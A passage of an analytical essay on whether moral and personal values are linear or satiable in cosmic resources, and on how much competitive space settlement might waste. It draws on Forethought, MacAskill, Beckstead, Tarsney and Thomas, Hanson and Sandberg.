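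Present-day studies measure what money can buy for a person with one body and perhaps eighty years to live. Bostrom and colleagues expect that superintelligent AI could lead to technology that keeps ageing and local accidents from limiting human lifespans. Some people alive today might then live for astronomically long periods. If each further year is worth as much to someone as the last, and takes the same amount of energy, doubling her energy supply doubles the value of her life. But if she values each year 1% less than the one before, even an endless life is worth only a hundred times its first year, and her desire for more years is satiable.

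Copies could use up resources much faster, because many of them can exist at once. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses "self-sims" to mean simulations of oneself or of people living according to one's own culture. Someone who wants copies only as insurance against accidents needs just a few. Someone who counts every copy's life as another life of her own can get a thousand times as much of what she wants from a thousand stars as from one. Preferences about cultures can differ in the same way. Someone who wants a language to survive needs only one lasting community of speakers, while someone who wants as many people as possible to speak it could use every reachable galaxy.

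A person could already be disposed to want as many copies of herself as possible, but her behaviour today would not reveal it because she cannot buy them. If technology made copies available, she could start buying them without any change in her character.

### When a weak linear want takes over

Forethought argues that a person with even a weak linear want will not be mostly satiable once they are extremely rich. Extremely rich people soon saturate the wants that have diminishing returns, so any linear preferences they have will determine most of their spending.

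Forethought illustrates the point with the value function

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10^-12)g.

Here x is spending on "basics", such as food, shelter and luxuries for one's biological self, y is spending on self-sims, and g is everyone's total spending on something that all people value a little, such as new civilisations full of flourishing lives. A unit of each costs $1.

After a person has spent x dollars on basics, the next dollar of basics adds about 1/(2√x). At $100 this is 0.05, twice what a dollar of self-sims adds. At $400 it falls to 0.025, and every dollar after that does more for her as self-sims. Someone with $10,000 therefore spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on self-sims, and someone with $100 trillion still spends only $400 on basics. A person acting alone spends nothing on the third good, because she values a dollar of self-sims five billion times as much. Once she stops spending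 on basics, she spends all the rest on her strongest linear want, unless many owners agree to pay for something they share.

Forethought says that the precise numbers are only illustrative, and the $400 is very sensitive to them. If the weight on self-sims is b, spending on basics stops at 1/(4b²) dollars. With b at 0.0025 instead of 0.025, it stops at $40,000, and a person with $10,000 buys no self-sims. "Any linear preferences at all" is therefore too strong for a want whose returns diminish as slowly as the square root's, unless the person's wealth is unlimited. The claim works better for wants that flatten quickly. Forethought also considers a want whose satisfaction rises in proportion to spending up to a threshold and then stops rising. In that case a person spends just enough to reach the threshold, however weak her linear want is.

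In Forethought's example, the linear want comes to account for most of the value as well as most of the spending. The person with $10,000 gets 20 units of value from basics and 240 from self-sims, so 92% of the total comes from the linear want. If waste destroyed half of her money, she would lose 48% of her value, close to the 50% that someone with purely linear values would lose.

With a satiable want in place of the square root, the share of stars a want receives can differ greatly from the share of value it supplies. Suppose the earlier holder of ten billion stars gets 99% of her value from a good life, with k at one star, and 1% from happy minds. Her first stars go to the good life, but each adds less than the last. After about a million stars, one more would add only a trillionth of her total value, the same as a star devoted to happy minds. She therefore gives the happy minds all the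 rest, 99.99% of her stars, even though they supply only 1% of her value. An observer who looked at how she used her stars would take her for a linear holder, although losing half of them would, as before, reduce her value by only 0.5%.

The proportional loss for such a person is roughly d times the fraction of her value that comes from the linear want. This fraction grows with her wealth. The linear want makes up half of her spending once she has about two million stars, but it supplies half of her value only when she is 500,000 times richer. She would then have about a trillion stars, four times as many as the Milky Way has. With a tenth of the endowment, or 10^19 stars, the happy minds would supply nearly all of her value, and she would lose almost the full d. No study of present-day incomes could detect a want that supplies only 1% of a person's value when she has ten billion stars.

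### Spending fixed fractions

Forethought also considers that people might spend a fixed fraction of their resources on each type of good, whatever it costs, so that no type comes to dominate their spending. Forethought thinks this matches how people today divide their money between goods that only they value and goods that many people value. When donors learn that some charities do a huge amount of good per dollar, they very rarely move money from their own consumption to charity.

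If people treated basics and self-sims in this way, someone who spent 90% of her money on basics when she had $10,000 would still spend 90% on them when she owned a galaxy. She would spend this way if her value were x^0.9 × y^0.1, where x is her spending on basics and y is her spending on self-sims. Doubling both kinds of spending doubles that product, so she is a linear holder and loses the full d to waste, even though her linear want never took over her spending. But someone whose value was the logarithm of the same product would divide her money the same way and lose far less to waste. We therefore cannot tell from people's budgets which of the two values they have. We could tell from their attitudes to risk, because the first person would accept any fair bet on her total resources and the second would not.

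It is hard to believe that anyone would spend nine tenths of a galaxy on food, shelter and luxuries for one body. Forethought offers another way to arrive at fixed fractions, by picturing a person as two agents who each care about only one kind of good and bargain over what she does. In John Nash's standard model of bargaining, the two sides settle on the division that maximises the product of their gains. This gives fixed fractions if, for example, each side's value grows with the square root of its resources, but not if one side is satiable. If a satiable side with k at one star and a linear side divide ten billion stars with equal bargaining power, the satiable side gets about 100,000 stars, or 0.001% of the total, which gives it 99.999% of everything it could want.

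## Which moral theories are linear in resources?

A person who could never use more than one star for herself may still believe that every wasted galaxy is a moral loss, depending on her view of what makes an outcome good. More resources can make lives better or make more lives possible, and moral theories disagree most about the value of extra lives. The calculations below are illustrations unless attributed to a named source.

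### Theories that add up lives

Total utilitarianism values a population by the sum of everyone's welfare, meaning how well each life goes for the person who lives it. It is linear because each additional happy life adds as much value as the last.

Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount, c, from each person's welfare before adding, so a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above c. This changes which lives are worth creating, but the theory is still linear. Suppose a life that uses r units of resources has a welfare of √r. The value per unit of resources is then (√r − c)/r, which is highest when r = 4c² and welfare is twice the critical level. A total utilitarian would instead give each life as few resources as a happy life can use. Under both theories, the best plan is the same for every galaxy, so twice as many galaxies produce twice the value.

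Prioritarianism gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. Returns diminish within each life but not across lives, so a second copy of a good society is worth as much as the first. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) call all three theories "additive", because each life contributes an amount that does not depend on anyone else's life.

Sufficiency views hold that what matters is whether people have enough. Tarsney and Thomas treat them as a special case of prioritarianism, and they are linear if each new person who has enough adds value. On another version, all that matters is how far people fall short of having enough, so there is nothing left to gain once everyone has enough. If a millionth of the Sun's output is enough for one person, ten thousand stars provide for ten billion people. A resource holder with this view could lose nearly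 its whole endowment without moral loss.

### Average and variable-value theories

Average utilitarianism values a population by its average welfare, so a second galaxy of equally happy people adds nothing. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, ten billion people have a welfare of 1. We can either raise them all to 2 or leave them as they are and create new people with a welfare of 1.5. A total utilitarian creates the new people if there would be more than about 6.7 billion of them. An average utilitarian never does, because the average would stay below 1.5 instead of rising to 2.

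Variable-value views lie between total and average utilitarianism. The simplest version multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that rises at first and then levels off. It behaves much like total utilitarianism when there are few people and like average utilitarianism when there are many. The population at which the function reaches half its maximum determines the view's saturation level.

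Average utilitarianism can still be linear if one individual's welfare can grow without limit. William MacAskill, a co-author of *No Easy Eutopia*, made this point in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, an online discussion hosted on the Effective Altruism Forum (Tremlett, 2025). He imagined creating a "Mr Utility Monster", whose wellbeing rises in proportion to his resources, and giving him everything. If N other people have ever lived, his welfare raises the average by roughly 1/N of what it adds to the total. This gain is smaller than the gain in the total, but it is still proportional to his resources.

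The argument depends on whether personal welfare can be linear in resources. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen expected diminishing returns when a fixed population receives more resources. MacAskill agreed for current technology, but thought that unlimited life extension might change this if wellbeing is proportional to the number of happy years. If a single life can't keep benefiting from a galaxy's worth of resources, MacAskill's argument fails and average utilitarianism looks satiable, at least while we ignore everyone outside our control.

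### Person-affecting views

Michael St Jules, an independent researcher who took part in the same discussion, summarised his view as "Make people happy, not make happy people". On a strict person-affecting view, creating a happy person does not make the world better, because nobody would have been worse off if that person had never existed. Waste then matters only if it affects people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. If those people's wants are satiable, the view is satiable too.

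MacAskill objected that nearly everything we do changes who will be born, so we can hardly benefit particular future people. St Jules pointed to "wide" versions, on which it is better for a happier person to exist than a less happy one, although creating either isn't better than creating neither. On such a view, a war that halves the number of future people but leaves each just as well off causes no loss. If the war instead makes each person poorer without changing their number, the loss is proportional to the number of people.

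Mogensen gave an argument against the idea that adding happy people is neutral. It compares four outcomes, in which numbers show welfare and a dash means that the person never exists. (The names are added here.)

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | – | – |
| B | 5 | – | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| D | 5 | −2 | 6 | – |

B and C have the same number of people at the same levels, so they seem equally good. C and D have the same people. Mogensen describes D as having more total welfare, although with his numbers both total 9. His argument requires only that D is no worse than C, and therefore no worse than B. If B were better than A, D would then be better than A too. But D differs from A only in that Cal also exists and is happy, which is not an improvement under neutrality. So B cannot be better than A, even though B replaces Ben's miserable life with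 two happy ones, a conclusion Mogensen finds absurd.

Lukas Gloor, another commenter, replied that the ranking of C and D depends on which people already exist, and that no single ranking holds from every starting point. St Jules was also willing to let the ranking of outcomes depend on which options are available. Mogensen answered that outcomes can come about without anyone choosing them, and then there is no set of options for the ranking to depend on. Defenders of neutrality can therefore avoid the argument's conclusion, but only by giving up a fixed ranking of outcomes.

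Even a compromise that gives extra people a small weight makes practically all the value at stake linear, because there could be so many of them. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, notes that the far future remains very important even at a weight of 1%. At that weight, the 10^35 possible lives that Bostrom and colleagues estimate would count as much as 10^33 existing people.

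### How much of the achievable value would a likely future capture?

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Forethought's Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill compare likely futures with a "best feasible future", at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future with more than half of that value is "mostly great". Such futures are likely on an easygoing view, but on a fussy view their probability is below 1%, say, given that humanity survives and nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome.

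| Kind of view | Share of achievable value in a likely future | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded and linear | Small | Nearly all resources must go to nearly the best use |
| Upper limit on the value of the whole universe | Small | Humanity's part is too small for the limit to matter |
| High limit on the difference humanity makes | Small | The reachable resources do not bring us near the limit |
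| Low limit on the difference humanity makes | Possibly large | A small part of the resources may be enough |

The last row assumes that one subtracts bads from goods before applying the limit. A view that weighs them separately can be fussy even with a low limit, because a tiny proportion of bads may spoil an otherwise good outcome.

Scale only partly explains why linear views are fussy, because the way resources are used also matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best use of a given amount of matter is probably far better than almost any other, just as the most effective health programmes do far more good per dollar than most. On a linear view, a civilisation that settles half of the endowment and gets 1% of the possible value from each star achieves only 0.5% of the total possible value. On a satiable view, the civilisation's scale makes up for this inefficiency.

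Moorhouse and MacAskill regard easygoing views as a narrow and rather implausible class. One of their objections is that a limit on the difference humanity makes can violate stochastic dominance. Someone with such a view may reject an option that gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some.

### How high is the upper limit?

The case for a low limit comes from common sense. At Tremlett's symposium, the commenter OscarD asked whether the best moral theory is linear in resources. MacAskill answered with "Common-sense Eutopia", a society that is much like the common-sense utopia described earlier and never leaves the solar system. He counted about 10^22 stars within reach. On a linear view, we should give up this society for a gamble that has a chance of just over one in 10^22 of creating an ideal society around every star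 and otherwise leads to near-term extinction. He called this implication "wild" and regarded it as the most serious problem for classical utilitarianism.

The philanthropic adviser Tyler John asked whether MacAskill was objecting only to tiny probabilities. MacAskill said he was not, and that he would also find it problematic to swap Common-sense Eutopia for a 10% chance of a version 20 times as large and a 90% chance of extinction.

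Mogensen suggested that what matters is whether some achievable futures are many orders of magnitude better than the default. He said they could be even if returns diminish and value has an upper limit, provided the limit is high enough. MacAskill granted this in principle. But he thought that people who believe in a limit do so because of common-sense intuitions, and that, by those same intuitions, a flourishing solar system would be more than halfway to the limit.

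Mogensen then gave another reason to think value has an upper limit. The axioms of expected utility theory require one when they are extended in the most natural way to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. Without a limit, one could construct a gamble with a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Every prize is finite, but the expected value is infinite, so the gamble is better than any guaranteed outcome. MacAskill agreed. This argument supports a limit but doesn't establish how high it is, so it doesn't support the claim about the solar system.

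The saturating curve from the earlier model, x/(x + k), shows how the height of the limit affects the value lost to waste. The table assumes that Common-sense Eutopia uses one star and that the whole endowment is 10^22 stars.

| Saturation level k | Common-sense Eutopia's share of achievable value | Loss if half the endowment is waste |
|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 50% | 1 part in 10^22 |
| 1 million stars | 1 part in a million | 1 part in 10^16 |
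| 1 galaxy (250 billion stars) | 1 part in 250 billion | 1 part in 40 billion |
| 10^20 stars | 1 part in 10^20 | 1% |
| 10^22 stars | 2 parts in 10^22 | 33% |
| No limit (linear) | 1 part in 10^22 | 50% |

MacAskill and Mogensen can therefore disagree greatly about the solar system without disagreeing about waste. If k is a million stars, some futures are, as Mogensen suggested, a million times better than Common-sense Eutopia, but losing half the endowment still hardly matters.

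Refusing MacAskill's gambles also doesn't show that someone's moral view is satiable. On the saturating curve, a person who refuses the 10% chance of a society 20 times as large must have a k below 18 stars. But someone for whom value grows with the square root of resources would refuse it too, because the larger society would be only about 4.5 times as valuable (√20), and a 10% chance of that is worth less than the smaller society for certain. She would also refuse the one-in-10^22 gamble, even though wasting half the endowment would reduce its value to her by 29%.

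John doubted that a low limit could be a basic moral truth. He wrote that it would be strange if having 10^12 people were great but having more were no better. David Manheim, another commenter, suggested that if near-identical lives add little, a limited number of people might exhaust the kinds of life worth having. The limit would then depend on how many valuable lives differ enough to count separately.

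### Beckstead's case against diminishing value

Beckstead's dissertation examines whether additional good periods of history are worth less and less. His cases concern time, but he argues that space should work the same way. Suppose that colonists could settle a nearby planet now or spend a billion years in suspended animation on the way to a distant one, arriving after life on Earth has ended. If extra people were worth much more when they lived after others than when they lived at the same time, it would be worth making the colonists' lives considerably worse to send them to the distant planet, which seems unreasonable. Relativity also implies that if two inhabited planets are too far apart for light to pass between them while they exist, whether they exist at the same time or one after the other depends on the observer, and the value of the two societies shouldn't depend on that.

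One of Beckstead's cases against an upper limit on value is the Very Last Colony. In this case, our descendants have flourished for 100 trillion years and can settle one final place for another billion. If value is already close to the limit, settling it adds almost no value. Beckstead finds this hard to believe, and harder still if the extension is 10^80 years. Worse, a colony that cannot add anything good could still go badly, for instance through an unforeseen plague, so someone who believes in the limit would have to reject it even if its prospects were excellent.

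Many people would say that the final billion years matter less after 100 trillion good years than after one billion. Beckstead suspects that they are judging those years as a proportion of the total. He cites an experiment in which people preferred saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 to saving 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. He says it would take more tests to show that the same bias affects judgments about the colonies.

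In another case, world leaders have decided that protecting future generations justifies an asteroid defence system. Scientists then discover countless happy civilisations about 10^1000 light years away. If value has a limit and those civilisations count towards it, defending the Earth now matters far less. Counting only what we can affect avoids this, but then a universe with terrible suffering beyond our reach and great happiness within it would be better than one with great happiness beyond our reach and terrible suffering within it, even if the region beyond our reach is far larger.

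Beckstead also considers views on which each extra period adds less value but the total has no upper limit. If the value of an extra period falls to 5% of its original level and stays there, the view is effectively linear for a large endowment, with a lower slope. If it keeps falling towards zero, as with the square root, good outcomes may count for too little against bad ones. Suppose a new period has a 90% chance of a quality of 100 and a 10% chance of −100, so its expected quality is 80. If good periods now count for only 5% but bad ones still count in full, the result is 4.5 − 10 = −5.5, so a period in which nothing good or bad happens would be preferable.

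The best answer to these arguments comes from the dissertation. Beckstead describes a dying woman with a ticket that gives her a 99.99% chance of one more happy year. The devil offers to multiply the years by ten if she accepts a slightly lower chance, and he keeps repeating the offer. Each trade seems worth making, but enough of them leave her with almost no chance of an astronomically long life. (Beckstead says 10,000 trades would reduce her chance to about one in 20,000. If each trade multiplies her chance by 0.9999, 10,000 trades would leave it at about 37%, and reaching one in 20,000 would take roughly 100,000.) If value is unbounded and she maximises its expected amount, she never stops trading. An upper limit on value gives her a reason to stop. Beckstead accepts that both positions have extremely unappealing consequences and offers no solution.

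His cases count more heavily against a low limit than against a high one. If the limit is so high that 100 trillion years of flourishing across the galaxy barely approaches it, the Very Last Colony still has considerable value. But a view with such a high limit is nearly linear over the resources we can reach and does not avoid MacAskill's gambles with the solar system, so no bounded view satisfies both sets of intuitions.

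### When lives beyond our control make a theory linear

Average utilitarianism has no fixed saturation level, because the value of adding a life depends on how many others there are. Tarsney and Thomas consider a "background population" of everyone our choice does not affect, including past humans and animals, and distant aliens. They prove that as this population grows, average utilitarians rank options more and more the way critical-level utilitarians do, with the critical level equal to the background population's average welfare.

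Suppose the second option in Tarsney and Thomas's example with ten billion people creates a trillion new people at welfare 1.5. Without a background population, an average utilitarian prefers to raise the existing people to 2. With a background population whose average welfare is 1, their formula implies that the preference reverses once the background exceeds about 10.4 billion. At 10.5 billion, creating the new people gives an overall average of about 1.490, while improving the existing lives gives 1.488.

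The reason is simple to see. Suppose that the background has Z people with an average welfare of c and we add N people with a welfare of w. The average rises by

(w − c) × N/(N + Z).

This is the saturating curve again, with the number of new lives in place of resources and the background population as k. If Z is tiny compared with N, adding more lives soon makes almost no difference. If Z is huge, we stay on the early, nearly straight part of the curve. The next table shows how much of our contribution we lose when waste halves the number of lives we can add.

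| Background as a multiple of what we could add | Loss at 50% waste |
|---|---|
| 10^-20 | 1 part in 10^20 |
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 10 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 49.98% |

A background population of a few trillion would therefore change how an average utilitarian ranks policies for the next century, but would not make her linear about the cosmic endowment. The background would have to be at least comparable in size to the population the endowment could support. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population, and plausibly orders of magnitude larger than the population of every place our actions could ever reach. If the second estimate is right, average utilitarians are practically linear.

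The welfare of beings elsewhere also matters to an average utilitarian. If distant aliens live better than anyone we could create, adding happy people lowers the average, so an average utilitarian would prefer to leave the stars unsettled and would not regret losing them.

Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for other theories. Variable-value views also approach critical-level utilitarianism, although the background they require can be arbitrarily large. Some egalitarian theories, which subtract a penalty for inequality, approach prioritarianism. An exception is a theory that ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person's welfare a fixed fraction of the weight given to the previous person's. With a large background, this theory implies that adding one excellent life can be so bad that no number of even better lives makes up for it, which Tarsney and Thomas call crazy.

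A theory with a limit on the value of the whole universe can become linear in the same way. On the saturating curve, if the universe already contains the equivalent of B well-used stars and we could add y more, the proportion of our contribution lost to waste is

L = d(B + k)/(B + k + (1 − d)y).

If k is one star, the theory is about as satiable as MacAskill's common-sense view. Suppose we have 10^20 stars and waste half of them. With nothing in the background, the waste reduces value by one part in 10^20. With 10^23 well-used stars elsewhere, using all of ours well would raise the value of the universe by only about one part in 10^26 of the maximum, but the waste would destroy 49.98% of that gain.

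This does not hold for every bounded theory. Suppose each additional star closes half of the remaining gap to the upper limit on value. Then our first star closes half the gap no matter how much the universe already contains, and a few dozen stars still achieve nearly everything we could. Forethought argues that small changes on a smooth curve are nearly linear, but this is true only if the change is small compared with the distance over which the curve bends. Here that distance is about one star, so a galaxy is not a small change.

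A large background also makes our contribution smaller in absolute terms. Beckstead points out that scaling down the value of every option equally doesn't change their moral ranking, but may change how someone weighs moral value against her own interests. Someone who holds such a theory could therefore agree that waste destroys half the good she could do and still decide that preventing it isn't worth a personal sacrifice.

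### Uncertainty between linear and satiable theories

Someone unsure which moral theory is right might score each option by multiplying its value under each theory by her confidence in that theory, then adding the results. A linear theory can dominate this sum even if she thinks it is probably false. How easily it does so depends on how she puts the theories on a common scale.

Suppose someone is unsure whether a satiable or a linear moral theory is correct. She can choose a flourishing solar system for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of the best use of 10^20 stars and a 90% chance of extinction. On the satiable theory, the solar system has 0.8 of the best future's value, as in Forethought's illustration. On the linear theory, it has 10^-20 of that value. The table shows how confident she must be in the linear theory before she takes the gamble.

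| What she treats as equal on both theories | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| The value of a flourishing solar system | About 1 in 10^19 |
| How much outcomes typically vary in value | 74% |
| The gap between extinction and the best future | 87.5% |

The middle figure uses the standard deviation as its measure of variation, and assumes a 10% chance of extinction, an 89% chance of a future the size of the solar system and a 1% chance of the best future. The methods in the lower two rows both prevent a barely credible linear theory from deciding everything. But Forethought's objection to the last method, about discovering that the universe is larger, also applies to the middle one unless she keeps using her old probabilities about the size of the future to set the scales.

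Beckstead argues that anyone with some confidence in an unbounded theory must either accept gambling everything on tiny chances or violate expected utility theory, however they compare the theories. Once they have fixed a scale, a large enough prize under the linear theory, multiplied by their confidence in that theory, outweighs anything a bounded theory can offer. To prevent this, they would have to rescale whenever larger prizes became possible or stop maximising expected value. One alternative to maximising is to divide their resources as two bargaining agents would, with one agent representing each theory, which would leave nearly all the stars for the linear theory.

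The choice of scale also determines how much waste she should accept to reduce other dangers. Suppose she is 1% confident in the linear theory and 99% confident in the satiable one, and can lower the risk of extinction only by letting half the endowment go to waste. If she treats the gap between extinction and the best future as equally large on both theories, the waste lowers expected value by 0.5%, so she should accept it for a reduction in risk of more than half a percentage point. If she instead treats a flourishing solar system as equally valuable on both theories, she should accept the waste only for a reduction of about 50 percentage points.

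## How much might competition waste?

A holder of linear values loses exactly the fraction d of the achievable value, so the size of d matters to them. Depending on the argument, d could be almost anything from negligible to nearly 1. It depends largely on how many stops settlers make on their way out and whether a rival who spends more also wins more. The calculations below are illustrations unless attributed to a named source.

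### Burning the commons

The economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) gives the best-known argument that competition would be very wasteful. In his model, a "seed" lands at an "oasis" such as a star and uses the resources there to grow a colony, which launches seeds of its own. Nobody owns an oasis until someone lands on it, and whoever lands first keeps it. Hanson thinks property rights in unsettled oases would be especially hard to enforce against seeds traveling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

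The settlers want different things, and some linger at each star while others leave as soon as they can. After enough generations, only descendants of the fastest remain at the outer edge of the wave, whatever the founders intended.

This selection determines how much a colony at the edge spends. Let N be the number of seeds it launches, and A the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. The expected number of survivors is

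G = N/A.

Suppose G is 2. A colony could then launch its seeds a little earlier or aim them a little farther, lose more of them, and still have descendants ahead of everyone else. Those descendants would become the new edge. This continues until G falls to 1, at which point only one seed per colony survives on average, even if each colony launches a trillion.

Colonies would also put a lot of resources into making seeds tougher. If seeds face a constant risk per light year, halving that risk means a colony needs only the square root of the original number for one to survive. For example, a million tougher seeds could replace a trillion ordinary ones, so a colony would be willing to put up to a million times as many resources into each.

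Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. He doesn't estimate what fraction of the resources is kindling, and the model doesn't determine it. He wanted to explain how a wave of alien settlers could have passed through our region even though astronomers see vast amounts of unused starlight and gas there. That explanation works only if the wave left a great deal behind. Hanson adds that slower waves might follow and take what the first one ignored.

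The energy used to launch seeds could be a very small part of the total. A colony that spent a million years using all the light of a star like the Sun to launch seeds would use about a ten-thousandth of the light that the star emits in its lifetime, and less than a ten-millionth of the energy in the star's mass. Settlers who can convert matter directly into energy could use far more, and much faster.

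### How many stops?

Selection needs many generations to work. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a later chapter by Hanson on the same kind of race, assumes that no seed can reliably and rapidly cross a million light years in one voyage, so settlers must keep stopping. It also assumes that technology has stopped improving and that launching seeds uses up resources that can't quickly be reused. Hanson puts at least a 5% chance on the full set of assumptions fitting at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now.

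A simple model shows how much the number of stops matters. Treat the reachable universe as a ball that settlers cross in m equal hops, and suppose that every colony burns everything around it except those founded on the last hop, which have nowhere left to go. The burnt region is then a smaller ball with (m − 1)/m of the full radius, so

d = (1 − 1/m)³.

With a single hop, d is practically zero, because only the home system burns. With two hops, an eighth of the total burns, with ten, 73%, and with a hundred, 97%. Hops of a million light years, out to the limit of 16.5 billion light years that Ord calculated, would leave about 0.02% unburned. These figures are upper limits on the share burned, since each colony may be able to burn only a small part of what surrounds it.

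Even with many stops, the burnt region need not stay empty. Hanson argues that a line of colonists can stay competitive at the frontier for a long time while occasionally leaving a few people behind to settle. The race selects against this habit only weakly, because it uses a tiny fraction of the resources of colonies already far behind. These stragglers could develop most of the oases in their region, including those the racers had abandoned. An invader would use up more resources in conquest than it gained, so the first to settle could keep what they had. How much they could do with it depends on what the racers had left, which Hanson again doesn't quantify.

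### Eudaimonians and Locusts

A thought experiment supports a lower estimate of the waste. Two civilisations start to spread through an empty universe at about the same time and from nearby places. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. They never pause to build anything worthwhile, so one might expect them to take almost everything.

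But the Eudaimonians can also expand at nearly full speed and start building only after they reach the most distant galaxies. Their probes then need only what the Locusts' probes need, plus instructions for what to do at the end. Any such probe must already carry an enormous amount of astronomical and technical data. The instructions might add a billionth to that data, which may itself account for only a small part of the probe's mass.

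Suppose the instructions slow the Eudaimonians by one part in a trillion. After travelling ten billion light years, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Chance differences in the distances between stars, or a few collisions with stray rocks, would matter more.

Even this handicap would eventually be decisive in an endless universe, but the accelerating expansion of space in ours limits how far anyone can get. If the Eudaimonians begin ten light years ahead, the Locusts need 10^13 light years to catch up, about 600 times the farthest that anything sent today can reach. The Eudaimonians can also guard against gradually turning into Locusts, because a probe, unlike living things that mutate as they reproduce, can compare redundant copies of its instructions and correct the errors.

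Most of this reasoning shows that the Eudaimonians can keep up in their share of resources, not that they waste little. They keep up by burning whatever is worth burning for speed. Their waste stays low because extra speed is useful only while unclaimed galaxies remain, and most of a ball's volume lies near its surface. A civilisation that stops burning resources halfway to the surface has burnt at most an eighth of the total.

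The Locusts would not stop there. If they hold half of the galaxies, they may burn every star in that half. The Eudaimonians would think this terrible, but the Locusts wanted it, so under the definitions used here it is misuse and doesn't count towards d.

### What speed costs

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculates what a settler in a hurry would have to spend. He assumes a civilisation with mature technology that can convert mass into energy perfectly. It turns a fraction f of its launch mass into probes and uses the rest to accelerate them. The speed follows from γ, the ratio of a moving object's total energy to its energy at rest. Because the launch conserves energy,

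γ = 1/f,

and the speed is √(1 − f²) times the speed of light.

Sandberg then asks how to reach every destination within range while making the last arrival as early as possible. The best plan sends faster probes to more distant places, so that all arrive together. If the fastest travel at practically the speed of light, f is 2/(3π − 2), or about 0.27. If all the probes instead had the same speed, the same f would correspond to a γ of 3.7, or 96% of the speed of light.

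So a settler in a great hurry converts about 73% of the launch mass into energy. The dissipation rate is far lower than that, because the launch mass is a minute part of what the probes can reach. Sandberg counts 10^22 stars in the reachable universe. By his formula, the mass of one solar system is enough to send about 54,000 tonnes of probes to each of those stars at a γ of 3.7. He gives a tenth of this, but his own figures for smaller targets fit the larger number. To brake from that speed, a probe with a perfect photon rocket must weigh about seven times as much as its payload. So 54,000 tonnes is enough for about 15 probes per star, each with the 500-tonne payload of Armstrong and Sandberg's heaviest design. The settler uses up one solar system out of 10^22, so d is 10^-22.

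Less favourable assumptions increase the resources needed, but not enough for someone with linear values to notice. If the probes brake with fusion rockets, which are much less efficient, sending one to every star would use up about 160,000 solar systems, or 2 parts in 10^17 of the total. A race might also push speeds far beyond any practical use. At a γ of 10^8, where Sandberg notes that even the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang becomes a hazard, sending one 500-tonne payload to every star with perfect rockets would use up about 5 × 10^13 stars, or five billionths of the total.

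Stopping for fuel does help. In one of Sandberg's examples, two groups race to a destination 200 light years away. The richer group has 80% of a solar system's resources, travels at 83% of the speed of light and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group can reach only 55%, so the trip would take it 361 years. If it first gathers resources from nearby systems, it can arrive after 214 years. It has to gather for at least seven years to win, but after more than 40 the rival's head start is too long. The richer group could have done the same, and Sandberg calls its failure to do so a major mistake.

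This somewhat supports Hanson's picture of frequent stops, though Sandberg's numbers suggest settlers would need few. A probe that accelerates only once, to half the speed of light, can reach about 4 billion light years, because the expansion of space gradually slows it. If it accelerates again every billion years, it reaches 7.5 billion. Continual acceleration adds only another 2%.

Sandberg concludes that his results do not support the view that large-scale settlement wastes significant resources. His calculation is convincing for the resources used for speed. It assumes very capable technology, but the margin is so large that these assumptions could be wrong by many orders of magnitude without making d important.

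### When more spending wins more

Sandberg points out that once both sides have reached the highest speed a probe can survive, neither can win by going faster. Each can still compete by launching more probes, hoping that one arrives first or that the rival's probes fail on the way. He compares these extra probes to lottery tickets and grants that very large numbers of them could use up any amount of resources.

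Economists have a standard way to model such a contest. Two rivals each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second one. If they spend a and b, the first rival wins a fraction a/(a + b) of the new galaxy and ends up with

½ − a + a/(a + b).

The first rival gains from raising a as long as b/(a + b)² is above 1. The second is in the same position, so they stop when each has spent a quarter of a galaxy. They then divide the new galaxy equally, as they would have if neither had spent anything. Together they have wasted half a galaxy out of two, so the dissipation rate is 25%.

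In a single round of this kind, d never exceeds one half, however many rivals take part. If the prize is enormous compared with what the rivals own, they spend everything they have, but may still waste little. For example, rivals who own one solar system between them can waste at most that one system, even if they are competing for 10^22 stars.

Competition can waste much more if the prizes come one after another and the winners of each round use their gains in the next. In each round, n equal rivals waste (n − 1)/n of the prize, if they have enough resources to do so and value each prize only for itself. Over many rounds, two rivals would waste about half of the endowment and ten about 90%. The number of stops therefore matters for this form of competition too, even if all the settlers would rather have kept the resources.

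The result depends heavily on how much spending affects the outcome. In the model, a rival who spends 10% more improves the odds by 10%. If the odds improved by only 1%, the rivals would waste a tenth as much. Spending might have a similarly weak effect in space settlement, because a second probe adds little when the first is very likely to arrive safely. If most probes fail, as in Hanson's model, each extra one adds much more.

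Competition can also waste resources without destroying them, by pushing rivals to use them too early. Sandberg cites earlier work arguing that most of the value of the universe's resources lies in using them in the far future, because computation takes less energy as the universe cools. He warns that using them too early could forfeit a factor of 10^30. Rivals who feared losing their stars might still use them straight away, since each would get some value from them. For a linear holder who wants as much computation as possible, this would be as bad as losing all but one part in 10^30 of the endowment. A satiable holder whose k is one star at today's efficiency would lose very little.

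### Would the rivals negotiate?

Rivals who want resources for some further purpose, such as making paperclips or happy minds, would all gain from a treaty against burning those resources, and advanced technology might make compliance easier to verify. A pure Locust has no reason to sign, because burning resources is what it wants. Few people today seem to have such values, so the first negotiations might not include any Locusts.

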